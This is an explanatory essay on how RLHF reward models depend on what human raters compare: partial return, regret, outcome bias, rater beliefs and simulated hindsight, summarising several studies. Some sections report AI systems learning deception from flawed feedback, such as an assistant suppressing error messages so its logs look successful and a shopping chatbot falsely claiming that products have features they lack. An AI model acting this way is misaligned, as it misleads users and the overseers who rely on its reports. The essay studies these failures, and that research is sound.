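| A: all the files are gone | 0 | −90 | 0 |
| B: half the files are back, and the copy will go on to save most of them | 50 | −10 | 16 |

Partial return gives the same score to a user who is about to recover everything and to one who has lost everything, because neither has collected anything yet. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same weakness with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Partial return penalizes the scrape but not the crash that hasn't happened yet, so a rater who followed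 it would prefer the first clip.

The other two formulas avoid this mistake but give different rankings to the clip where the user lost everything. By change in expected return, it is the worst of the four clips. By regret, it is as good as any clip of A and better than the clip of B, because running the repair was the best decision available.

### Where luck comes in

The disagreement disappears when every action has a certain result. In that case $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. If we substitute this into the formula for regret, the values of all the states in between cancel, which leaves

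$$R(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - G(\tau) - V^*(s_n) = -\Delta(\tau)$$

For a user who knows the disk is sound, the start is worth 100. The clip of B then has a change in expected return of $50 + 30 - 100 = -20$ and a regret of 20. For both the completed and half-finished clips of A, the change in expected return and the regret are zero.

When chance plays a part, the two differ by the agent's luck at each step:

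$$\Delta(\tau) = -R(\tau) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The term in brackets is how much better the outcome was than expected from the action. For A it is $+10$ nine times in ten and $-90$ once in ten, which averages zero. Luck therefore cancels out across many clips, but it can decide any single comparison.

A learner can also infer different things from the two kinds of rater. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A rater who follows partial return without error prefers a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so a learner can't tell from these choices whether the agent should gamble. A rater who follows regret prefers both gambling clips to the safe one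 when the prize is 11, even the clip that ends in a loss. When the prize is 9, this rater prefers the safe clip to both gambling clips.

The fourth reading has the same limit when outcomes are certain to happen, because choices between them reveal an order but not the size of the gaps. A rater who judges results is in effect comparing outcomes that have already happened, while one who judges decisions compares outcome distributions. Error-free choices based on partial return or on change in expected return both have this limit, because both depend on how the gamble turned out.

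### The delivery van

Knox and colleagues built a game to find out what people compare, in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs \$1 on ordinary road and \$2 on brick. Coins add \$1 and roadblocks cost \$1. Reaching the destination pays \$50 and hitting a sheep costs \$50, and either ends the run. Workers on Mechanical Turk learned these rules by driving the van, aiming to make as much money as possible. Each worker then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could call a pair equal. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

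To measure how well each formula predicted these choices, they used the same kind of loss that developers use to fit reward models. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Regret fitted better than partial return, but neither fit was close. A loss of 0.57 corresponds roughly to giving the rater's actual choice a probability of 0.57. However, pairs that raters called equal raise the loss, since no model can score below 0.69 on them.

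A second test used only pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. Raters' choices still correlated, at about 0.3, with the change in the van's prospects between the start and end of each clip. So raters were considering where the van ended up as well as what it had earned.

The game can't show whether raters discounted luck, because the van always went where the driver sent it. Regret and change in expected return were therefore the same number with opposite signs. The result counts against partial return but supports these two formulas equally.

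Knox and colleagues also trained agents on the choices. When they divided the data into small sets of about 18 to 90 choices, learning with regret led to near-optimal driving more often than learning with partial return. With larger sets, both methods succeeded, but partial return did so only because the researchers had collected extra pairs in which one clip ended early. Without those pairs, partial return produced an agent that drove worse than one that moved at random.

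The reason is that comparisons don't determine the constant added to every step's reward. Adding \$2 per step doesn't change the predicted choices between equally long clips, but it turns a cost of \$1 per move into a gain of \$1, so an agent earns more by moving forever than by arriving. Regret doesn't have this problem, because adding \$2 would change which actions are best and so which clips have the lowest regret.

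### Using regret as if it were reward

Most developers fit scores on the assumption that raters compare partial returns. If raters in fact compare regret, what does the fit produce? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, answer that it approximates the optimal *advantage*, which is the regret of a single step with the sign reversed:

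$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

For the disk, the advantage is 0 for A, $-16$ for B and $-30$ for C. In any state, the best action scores 0 and every worse action scores below 0. An agent that maximizes the sum of these scores can get at most zero, which it reaches by taking a best action at every step. Knox and colleagues prove that the agent therefore behaves just as it would with the true reward. It also learns faster, because each score already includes the long-term consequences of the action.

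This seems to conflict with Marklund and colleagues' finding that an agent can get stuck when a learned score includes later benefits. In their three-state example, the score rewards the agent for being near the goal, so the agent stays there. An advantage instead scores the agent's action. Staying at the instrumental goal for one more step gives a reward of $-1$ and uses up a step that would otherwise earn 0.99 on average, so its advantage is $-1.99$. Moving on has an advantage of 0, so the agent moves on.

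That protection requires the best action in every state to score exactly zero, and scores fitted to limited data will be slightly off. If an agent can go round in a circle and the fitted scores add up to even slightly more than zero, it will go round forever. If every circle adds up to less than zero, the agent will finish as soon as it can, even in a task where it would do better to keep going. In 1,080 training runs on small grid games, using the scores as rewards sometimes did worse than taking the highest-scoring action in each state, and the sign of the best circle's total was a good guide to when. Knox and colleagues recommend the simpler method when raters are known to judge by regret.

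The usual way of training language models makes the two methods identical. Training treats each response as a complete task and favours the one with the highest score, ignoring any reward from later turns. All the responses in a comparison also answer the same prompt, so $V^*$ is the same for each and cancels. A reward model that scores A, B and C at 90, 74 and 60 predicts the same choices as one that scores them at 0, $-16$ and $-30$, and both rank A first. Knox and colleagues conclude that InstructGPT, Llama 2 and similar models fit either description, and they prefer the one based on regret because it explains why ignoring later turns does no harm.

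The distinction would matter for an assistant that is scored at every turn of a long conversation. If the scores were true advantages, a needless second backup would score below zero, and the assistant would have no reason to suggest it. But comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, so they can't determine which scores are below zero. A developer who added up such scores could end up with an assistant that prolongs conversations or one that cuts them short, and the raters' choices would be consistent with either.

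### Changing what raters compare

Formulas that describe raters badly need not be replaced if raters can change instead. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people follow a chosen formula without altering what they valued. They used the van game again, taught everyone the same rewards, and compared three methods:

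- **Showing the quantity.** Each clip appeared with its partial return or its regret. Nobody told the raters to use the number, and the question was "Which shows better behavior?"
- **Training the raters.** Raters learned to calculate one quantity, practised choosing by it with feedback, and then judged new clips. The question named the quantity, as in "which path has the highest score so far?" for partial return.
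- **Rewording the question.** Raters had no special training. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", aimed at partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", aimed at regret.

Two further experiments made the task harder. In one, raters trained on the van game and then judged clips of a spaceship flying to Earth, with different rewards. In the other, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, so regret and change in expected return differed. Entering a tunnel was a good gamble far from the destination but a poor one close to it. For this game, the researchers used a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to target change in expected return.

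The table gives the share of choices that each formula predicted correctly.

| Method | Target formula | Raters (method / control) | Control group | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
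| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Rewording, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Every method moved raters towards partial return, and all four shifts were statistically significant. Showing or teaching regret also moved raters towards it within the same game. The remaining changes were too small or too uncertain to count as effects.

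In all four experiments without tunnels, regret predicted the choices of the untrained control groups better than partial return did, which agrees with the earlier study. This left less room to improve regret's predictions. It also suggests that partial return is an unnatural way to judge a clip, although people can follow it when asked. Raters trained to use regret also agreed with their rule more than those trained to use partial return, averaging 6.3 versus 4.2 on a scale where 7 meant "always agreed".

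Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the methods did more than teach people the rules of the game better, because raters who understood the rewards better should have moved closer to both formulas. Instead, in the experiments that showed or taught a quantity, each group's choices fitted its own target formula best.

#### Why regret didn't carry over to the new game

Raters trained on partial return applied it to the spaceship easily, since it only requires adding up what has happened so far. To calculate regret, a rater has to work out the best possible route from wherever the ship ends up, in a game they have only just learned. On seven-point scales, raters trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2, where higher is harder) and rated themselves worse at calculating their quantity (4.6 against 6.0). But they agreed more with their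 rule (6.6 against 4.8).

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the training tired people out. They suggest teaching regret as a quick judgement instead, since untrained raters already come close to it without calculating anything. With ten people in each group and a control group already at 72.9 percent, the result could also mean the raters had little left to learn.

Training on the van game still improved the rewards that a learner recovered from choices about the spaceship, even for regret. Within the van game, however, raters followed the partial return formula more closely, but the learner often failed to find a good reward. Few of the clips in that experiment ended early, so the learner couldn't determine the constant described above. Adding 50 artificial choices about clips that ended early improved the results considerably. Even with an exactly correct model of how raters choose,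 a learner can therefore lack the comparisons it needs.

#### A label without a fixed meaning

In the training experiment, every group judged the same 500 pairs of clips after learning the same rewards. Partial return predicted about half of the choices in one group and three quarters in another. A dataset would store both groups' choices in the same form, so a learner given no information about the training would infer different rewards for the two groups, even though both had learned the same ones.

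Even after training, however, a quarter of the choices departed from the formula. In every group that saw a reworded question without tunnels, the van's prospects at the end of a clip still appeared to affect the choice. The results of the rewording experiment also come from a selected group, because the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people for failing comprehension and attention checks.

Of the five experiments, only the one with tunnels could separate judging the decision from judging its outcome, and its results were inconclusive. In the control group, change in expected return predicted 67.8 percent of choices and regret predicted 65.9 percent. Asking about "better decision-making" didn't move raters towards regret. The question aimed at change in expected return unintentionally did move them towards regret, and the shift was statistically significant when measured by the models'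 losses. A developer therefore can't assume that raters will make the kind of judgement a question's wording seems to call for.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgement. Labels about results would show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and labels about decisions would show that buying a ticket is a bad idea. In the disk example, choices about results would show that losing every file is worse than saving half of them, which the choice of A over B left open. Choices about decisions would then limit how much worse it can be.

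### Outcome bias

Psychologists had already found that people struggle to judge a decision apart from its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told students everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, including the probabilities, and then how the decision turned out. Because the result added no information about the quality of the decision, any effect it had on the students' judgments was a bias.

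In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from $-3$ (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8 percent of patients. When the physician decided to operate and the man survived, the average rating was 0.85. When the man died, it was $-0.05$. Across all matched cases, a good result raised ratings by 0.70 points on average. The researchers asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no, but their ratings were also higher when the result was good.

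It can be unclear what a physician in a medical case might have known, so the third experiment used gambles. Forty students rated choices on a scale from $-30$ to 30, including a man's choice between \$200 for certain and an 80 percent chance of \$300. The average rating was 7.5 when he gambled and won, and $-6.5$ when he gambled and lost. Regret would give the win and the loss the same score, since the decision and the odds were the same.

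The ratings also depended on what would have happened under the other choice. When the man took the \$200, students rated his choice at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if they learned it would have won. None of the three formulas can produce this difference, because each depends only on the path the person took and the odds at the time. A rater who compares clips side by side might likewise judge one agent partly by what happened to the other.

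Baron and Hershey addressed the possibility that students took "a bad decision" to mean one that ended badly. In the fourth experiment, they analysed only the ratings of people who had said that results shouldn't count, and still found a small bias of 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. In the fifth, 111 students said whether they would let another student choose between two decks of cards on their behalf, with \$20 for each red card drawn. One deck was half red, and the proportion of red cards in the other was unknown.

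| Other student's first choice and results | More willing to let them decide | Less willing |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck, won both times | 13 | 1 |
| Mystery deck, lost both times | 3 | 12 |
| Ordinary deck, won both times | 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary deck, lost both times | 2 | 8 |

The other student always switched decks for the second draw. Switching made sense after a loss with the mystery deck, because the black card suggested that the deck held fewer red cards, but it made less sense after a win. People nevertheless trusted the lucky student more and the unlucky one less.

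The original samples were small, and in the first four experiments each person saw the same decision with both results, which might have led people to think that results mattered. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online and showed each person only one result. The bias was larger than before, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among people who said that results shouldn't be considered, it was 0.64, with a plausible range of 0.21 to 1.08.

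Given these findings, the question about decision-making may have failed in the tunnel experiment because raters tried to judge the driver's decision but still gave credit for a lucky exit. This is a guess, since each group had only ten raters.

Outside the laboratory, paying attention to results is often reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know the odds. Someone who sees a repair destroy a disk may sensibly conclude that the repair was riskier than it sounded. The bias is marking a decision down for a bad result when the judge already knows the odds.

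This problem would especially affect ratings collected after users have followed the advice. Suppose someone compares pairs of users, one who followed A and one who followed B, and always picks the advice that turned out better. The fitted scores would match those from raters who imagine one outcome for each response, and wouldn't reflect how bad a total loss is.

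## How the rater's beliefs about outcomes enter the learned reward

In the fourth reading's hospital example, losing the only patient records has a utility of $-1{,}000$, so a well-informed rater would pick response B, the backup, over response A. But a rater who thinks the repair command never fails expects a full recovery from A, so they value A at 100 and pick it. We can't tell from this choice how bad a total loss is, because the rater doesn't think one can happen.

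A learner that assumes the rater's beliefs are accurate will still infer from a single choice of A that total loss has a utility above $-160$, the limit from the fourth reading. More choices make the mistake worse. If the rater makes random errors with $s = 16$, they pick A 84 percent of the time. A learner that knows $s$ and the other three utilities can fit that figure only if A averages 100, which requires total loss to be worth 100, the same as recovering every record. The learner then values C, the harsher repair command, at 100, when C really averages $-340$.

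### Learning goals and beliefs together

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a way for a learner to separate what a rater wants from what the rater expects. They assume that raters score a trajectory segment $\tau$ by its *bootstrapped return*:

$$G(\tau) + V(s_n)$$

$G(\tau)$ is again the partial return, the sum of the reward $r$ over the steps in the clip. $V(s_n)$ is the further reward the rater expects after the clip's last state, $s_n$. The change in expected return, described in the previous section, also counts future reward, but it uses the correct value $V^*$, whereas the rater's $V$ may be wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together, then trains the agent on $r$ alone.

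Their example is a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible. One clip has a penalty of 1 and leaves the robot at the left edge, while the other has a penalty of 2 and leaves it nearer the treasure. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the second clip. But someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the first.

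Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around but the rater thinks it does. A learner that knows the true map and assumes the rater is comparing regret on it will infer a large reward on the left that the rater never intended. If the learner instead assumes the rater is comparing bootstrapped returns, it can give the left edge a high $V$ and leave the reward at the treasure.

The data can separate $r$ from $V$ because a step's reward counts wherever the step occurs in a clip, while $V$ counts only for the last state. If two clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels and only the rewards affect the choice. Comparisons between clips that end in different states then provide information about $V$.

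Marklund and Van Roy's theorem rests on two axioms:

- **Reward representation:** some reward function captures the rater's preferences between lotteries over endless futures. The rater prefers a higher average reward per step and uses the remaining difference in total reward to break ties.
- **Alignment:** the rater imagines how the agent will act and how the world will respond, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. In this imagined world, the starting state must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

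The theorem shows that some pair $(r, V)$ then reproduces all the rater's preferences between clips, and that the $r$ in any such pair ranks endless futures as the rater does. This holds even if the world the rater imagines is entirely wrong. False beliefs can shift $r$ only by the same constant at every step, and that shift doesn't change which endless future is better.

The experiment tested the method on two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the walls were solid, and the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning took longer when the raters gave more weight to the future, and less time when both clips ended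 in the same state.

### Why the method doesn't carry over to text

Marklund and Van Roy stress that their result relies on clips that include outcomes, so a rater can partly see whether the agent is meeting their goals. A text response ends before anyone has followed it. The rater's expectations about what will happen to the records are therefore part of $V$, which is 100 after A and 74 after B for the overconfident rater. The learner can recover at most the sum of $r$ and $V$ from the labels. Assigning the whole sum to $r$ repeats the original mistake, while assigning it all to $V$ and discarding it leaves nothing to train on. $V$ can't cancel either, because two different texts never leave the conversation in the same state.

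The second axiom also fails, because it implies that events in a clip have only temporary effects, and the loss of records is permanent. The proof also defines reward on states that the rater observes, and the rater doesn't observe the condition of the disk.

A developer could avoid the first problem by showing raters what users did next, until they either got their files back or lost them. A clip that ended in a loss would then lower $r$ for that loss, however unlikely the rater had thought it was. This would work only if the rater judged by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy show that if raters judge by regret and have false beliefs about the environment, none of the three formulas lets a learner recover the raters' goals.

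### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a record of what happened can leave things out. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see an observation $o$, such as a log file, and have to guess the full course of events $\tau$. The rater's belief $B(\tau \mid o)$ gives the probability of each course of events in light of the observation, and $G(\tau)$ is its total reward. The rater compares averages under this belief:

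$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_\tau B(\tau\mid o)\,G(\tau) - \sum_\tau B(\tau\mid o')\,G(\tau)\Big]\Big)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the rater chooses. The model is the expected-utility model of the fourth reading, with the rater's own probabilities. Standard reward learning ignores $B$, so it assigns each course of events the reward a rater would guess from the log. An agent trained on those rewards learns to produce logs that look good.

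In one example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. The total reward is 11 if both installations succeed and 1 if the assistant stops after the driver. If CUDA fails, the total is $-4$ when the log shows the error and $-5$ when the assistant has suppressed the error message. A log that shows only a successful driver installation could mean that the assistant stopped there or that it suppressed an error. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, the rater's expected total reward for that log is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$.

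| What the assistant does after the driver | True average | Average as judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and suppresses any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on this rater's choices therefore favours suppressing errors, even though the rater is quite suspicious. Suppression keeps its advantage until the rater thinks more than five in six such logs conceal a failure. But once the assistant always suppresses errors, every such log conceals a failure, and a rater who knew this would value the log at $-5$ and judge the policy correctly. Lang and colleagues show more generally that the gap disappears for a perfect reasoner who knows the agent's policy and how the environment works, although they consider this case unrealistic.

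They also prove that when observations follow deterministically from events, a policy that looks best to raters but isn't must have at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy makes raters overestimate its results more than the best policy would. In *overjustification*, it gives up real reward to stop raters underestimating its results. For example, an assistant overjustifies when it adds unwanted detail to the log to convince a sceptical rater that an installation worked.

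#### When the learner knows the rater's beliefs

Lang and colleagues prove that a learner that knows $B$ can recover the true returns, up to a constant, unless some change to the rewards would alter the returns without altering the rater's average for any observation. The CUDA example allows such a change. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were switched off, so the learner can infer from the choices only an average of the rewards for those two cases. It could assign a huge reward to success with errors suppressed and a very low one to success with errors logged, and still predict every choice.

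In simulations of four cases, standard training never found the best policy. Training that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the case in the table, the agent still suppressed errors.

Real raters' beliefs are known only roughly, but Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in $B$ cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided the choices would determine the returns if $B$ were known exactly. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a related guarantee for a learner that must also estimate how the environment works. That guarantee depends on the average error in beliefs over a clip, because raters compare totals.

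Knowing the rater's beliefs about the hospital's disk would prevent the false conclusion but wouldn't reveal the utility of total loss. The overconfident rater gives total loss a probability of zero under A, so its utility doesn't affect their choice. If the rater thought that one disk in a hundred was broken, the learner could infer only the limit of $-2{,}230$ from the fourth reading, which a utility of 0 would also satisfy. To learn more, the learner needs comparisons in which the rater takes the possibility of total loss seriously, perhaps between B and C.

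### Showing raters a simulated outcome

Someone rating advice has to predict what will happen if a user follows it, and the response can influence that prediction. If A mentions the one-in-ten risk of total loss, a rater who trusts A and values total loss at 0 will value the response at 90. If A leaves out the risk, the same rater will value the response at 100, although users who follow either version face the same risk. Training on these choices therefore rewards leaving out the warning.

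Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how much damage this does and whether raters judge better after seeing a simulated outcome. They built three tasks in which a chatbot advises a customer on choosing a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each conversation covers three options, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot has the full list of features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and sometimes also wants the lowest price.

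The true utility of a decision is:

- 0 if the customer chooses nothing;
- $-1$ if the chosen option lacks the required feature;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. The labels came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The model played the customer, made the decision and then judged which of two shops had given more satisfactory service. It judged straight after the conversations when giving immediate feedback, but under "partial hindsight" it was first told whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

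The table gives results for the smaller Llama-2-7B, trained as a shopping assistant. PPO, unlike DPO, trains on scores from a reward model. Both satisfaction and utility range from $-1$ to 1.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

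With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and customers were happy until they discovered the claims were false. The restaurant and course tasks followed the same pattern. When the simulated customers saw an outcome before giving feedback, they were harder to please, but the chatbot gave much better advice.

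The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, PPO training still reached a utility of 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator doesn't see what the chatbot told the customer, so a false claim can't improve the simulated outcome. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025), a related project, uses simulation to revise a response before anyone sees it. It tested this on a disguised version of Volkswagen's decision to cheat in emissions tests. The first response missed the danger, and the revised one warned of legal and reputational risks. But this was a single case, and the researchers already knew how it had ended.

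A rater with partial hindsight can also miss what a response left out. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only a \$950 model and left out a suitable one at \$770. The customer bought the \$950 model. With partial hindsight, a rater would learn that it had the right racks, but not that there was a cheaper alternative.

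#### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Half used a version trained on immediate feedback, and half used a version trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Afterwards, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

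| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate reflects whether buyers chose to return the product. The first ratings hardly differ, so a developer who collected only those would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

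These participants evaluated finished chatbots, so their judgements didn't train either one. To check the language model's training labels, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because ten matches in a row would occur about 6 percent of the time even if the true rate of agreement were only 75 percent.

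### One outcome per label

In the shopping task, a product either has the required feature or doesn't, so the rater learns everything about that purchase from one simulated outcome. With the disk, the same advice can end in several ways. If raters choose by comparing one simulated outcome per response, the fitted score again depends on how often a response wins.

Random errors don't solve this problem. Suppose raters see one outcome of A and one of B, drawn independently, and choose between them with $s = 16$. They pick A 73.3 percent of the time if total loss is worth 0 and 73.2 percent if it is worth $-1{,}000$. Raters who knew the odds and compared averages would pick A 73 percent of the time in the first case and 0.5 percent in the second. Simulation would correct the overconfident rater's belief that A never fails, but the learner would still pick A for the hospital.

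Liang and colleagues define the value of hindsight as an average over simulated futures, but comparing two sampled futures doesn't measure that average. A developer could instead show the rater many outcomes of each response at once, or state how often each outcome occurs. Rating single outcomes and averaging the ratings would also work if the ratings measured utility, but a scale from 1 to 5 can't represent a loss fifty times as bad as the others.

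Any such method needs a simulator with accurate probabilities, and training the simulator on comparisons can distort them. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines models that list possible outcomes in words and assign each a probability. One such model initially estimated the probability of a hazard to within 2.4 percentage points. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur in the situation described. This error was predictable from the training objective before training began, so the judge's honesty did not prevent it.

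A model can instead learn to forecast from events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 questions about events that had already happened, using only news from before each event. If the model gave a probability $p$, its reward was $\ln p$ when the event happened and $\ln(1-p)$ when it didn't. Each question has only one outcome, yet this reward is highest on average when $p$ is the true probability. If one disk in ten is broken, the average reward is $-0.33$ for a forecast of 0.1 and $-0.69$ for a forecast of 0.001, because the lower forecast gets a reward of $-6.91$ whenever a disk is broken. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training cut the mean squared error from 0.247 to 0.179.

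This method estimates $p$ but not $u$. A developer could combine it with human judgement by showing raters the forecast for each response and asking which they would choose. The developer would then know which probabilities the raters had seen, but would still have to assume that the raters believed them.

Developers could also wait to collect ratings until users have seen the real outcomes. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a deployment study, asked people to rate a language model's responses again after acting on them. People often changed their ratings, particularly for accuracy and relevance, and the paper concludes that immediate ratings may overestimate how useful responses are. Waiting corrects some of the raters' false beliefs, but it also makes the ratings depend partly on luck again. A user whose disk happened to survive A will probably rate it highly, and outcome bias affects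 people even when they know the odds.

### Beliefs about who will carry out the plan

The outcome of a choice also depends on the skill of whoever acts next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two routes for a self-driving car. One runs straight to the destination along the edge of a cliff, and the other is longer but stays well away from the cliff. The rater sees clips in which the car drives both routes safely. The cliff route is better for a car that can repeat the drive perfectly, but a car that imitates it with small errors may go over the edge.

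The regret formula in the previous section assumes the agent will act as well as possible after each step. Dandekar and colleagues replace that assumption with the rater's belief about how the agent will act. They define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best trained agent, given the clips available for comparison. If the agent will still drive clumsily after training, a rater who assumes perfect driving can therefore give worse labels than one who expects mistakes.

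They also bound the harm from a mistaken belief. Let $\delta$ be the rater's error about the value of one action in one state, compared with the ideal belief, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. Then

$$J_{\text{mistaken}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{ideal}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J$ is the trained agent's average total reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 2 costs at most 20. The proof assumes one-step clips, raters who never choose at random, and an agent that obeys every label and learns each state separately. Language models don't meet the last condition, since a label for one prompt also changes their responses to others.

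In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues made agents act at random a fixed share of the time and varied the share that the rater assumed. An agent that never acted at random had an average return of 7.9 when the rater assumed correctly, but 1.7 when the rater assumed 30 percent random actions. An agent that acted at random half the time averaged $-7.4$ when the rater assumed correctly and $-8.5$ when the rater assumed no random actions. Correct beliefs weren't always best, because an agent that acted at random 10 percent of the time did better when the rater assumed it never did.

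They then tested whether beliefs about an agent's ability change people's choices. One group watched a simulated car overtake safely and obey the traffic laws, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips showing only legal driving, one faster and one more cautious in each pair. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

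People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car did. The difference was small but statistically significant ($p = 0.015$). The group with no introductory video didn't differ significantly from either group. The analysis used only answers people gave with extremely high confidence, so the results may not apply to less certain choices.

Participants' written comments suggest that the videos changed their beliefs about the car, since GPT-4 rated the comments of those who saw the crash as expressing more concern about its safety. But a crash video may also make accidents easier to picture, or make people care more about avoiding them. A learner would need to distinguish these effects because thinking less of the car changes $p$, while disliking accidents more changes $u$.

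Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters examples of the agent's current behaviour before they choose, and updating the examples as training proceeds. The examples have to be representative, because a developer could steer the labels by showing only successes. For written advice, the equivalent would be to show raters how users carry out instructions like those in A, including users who type the repair command incorrectly.
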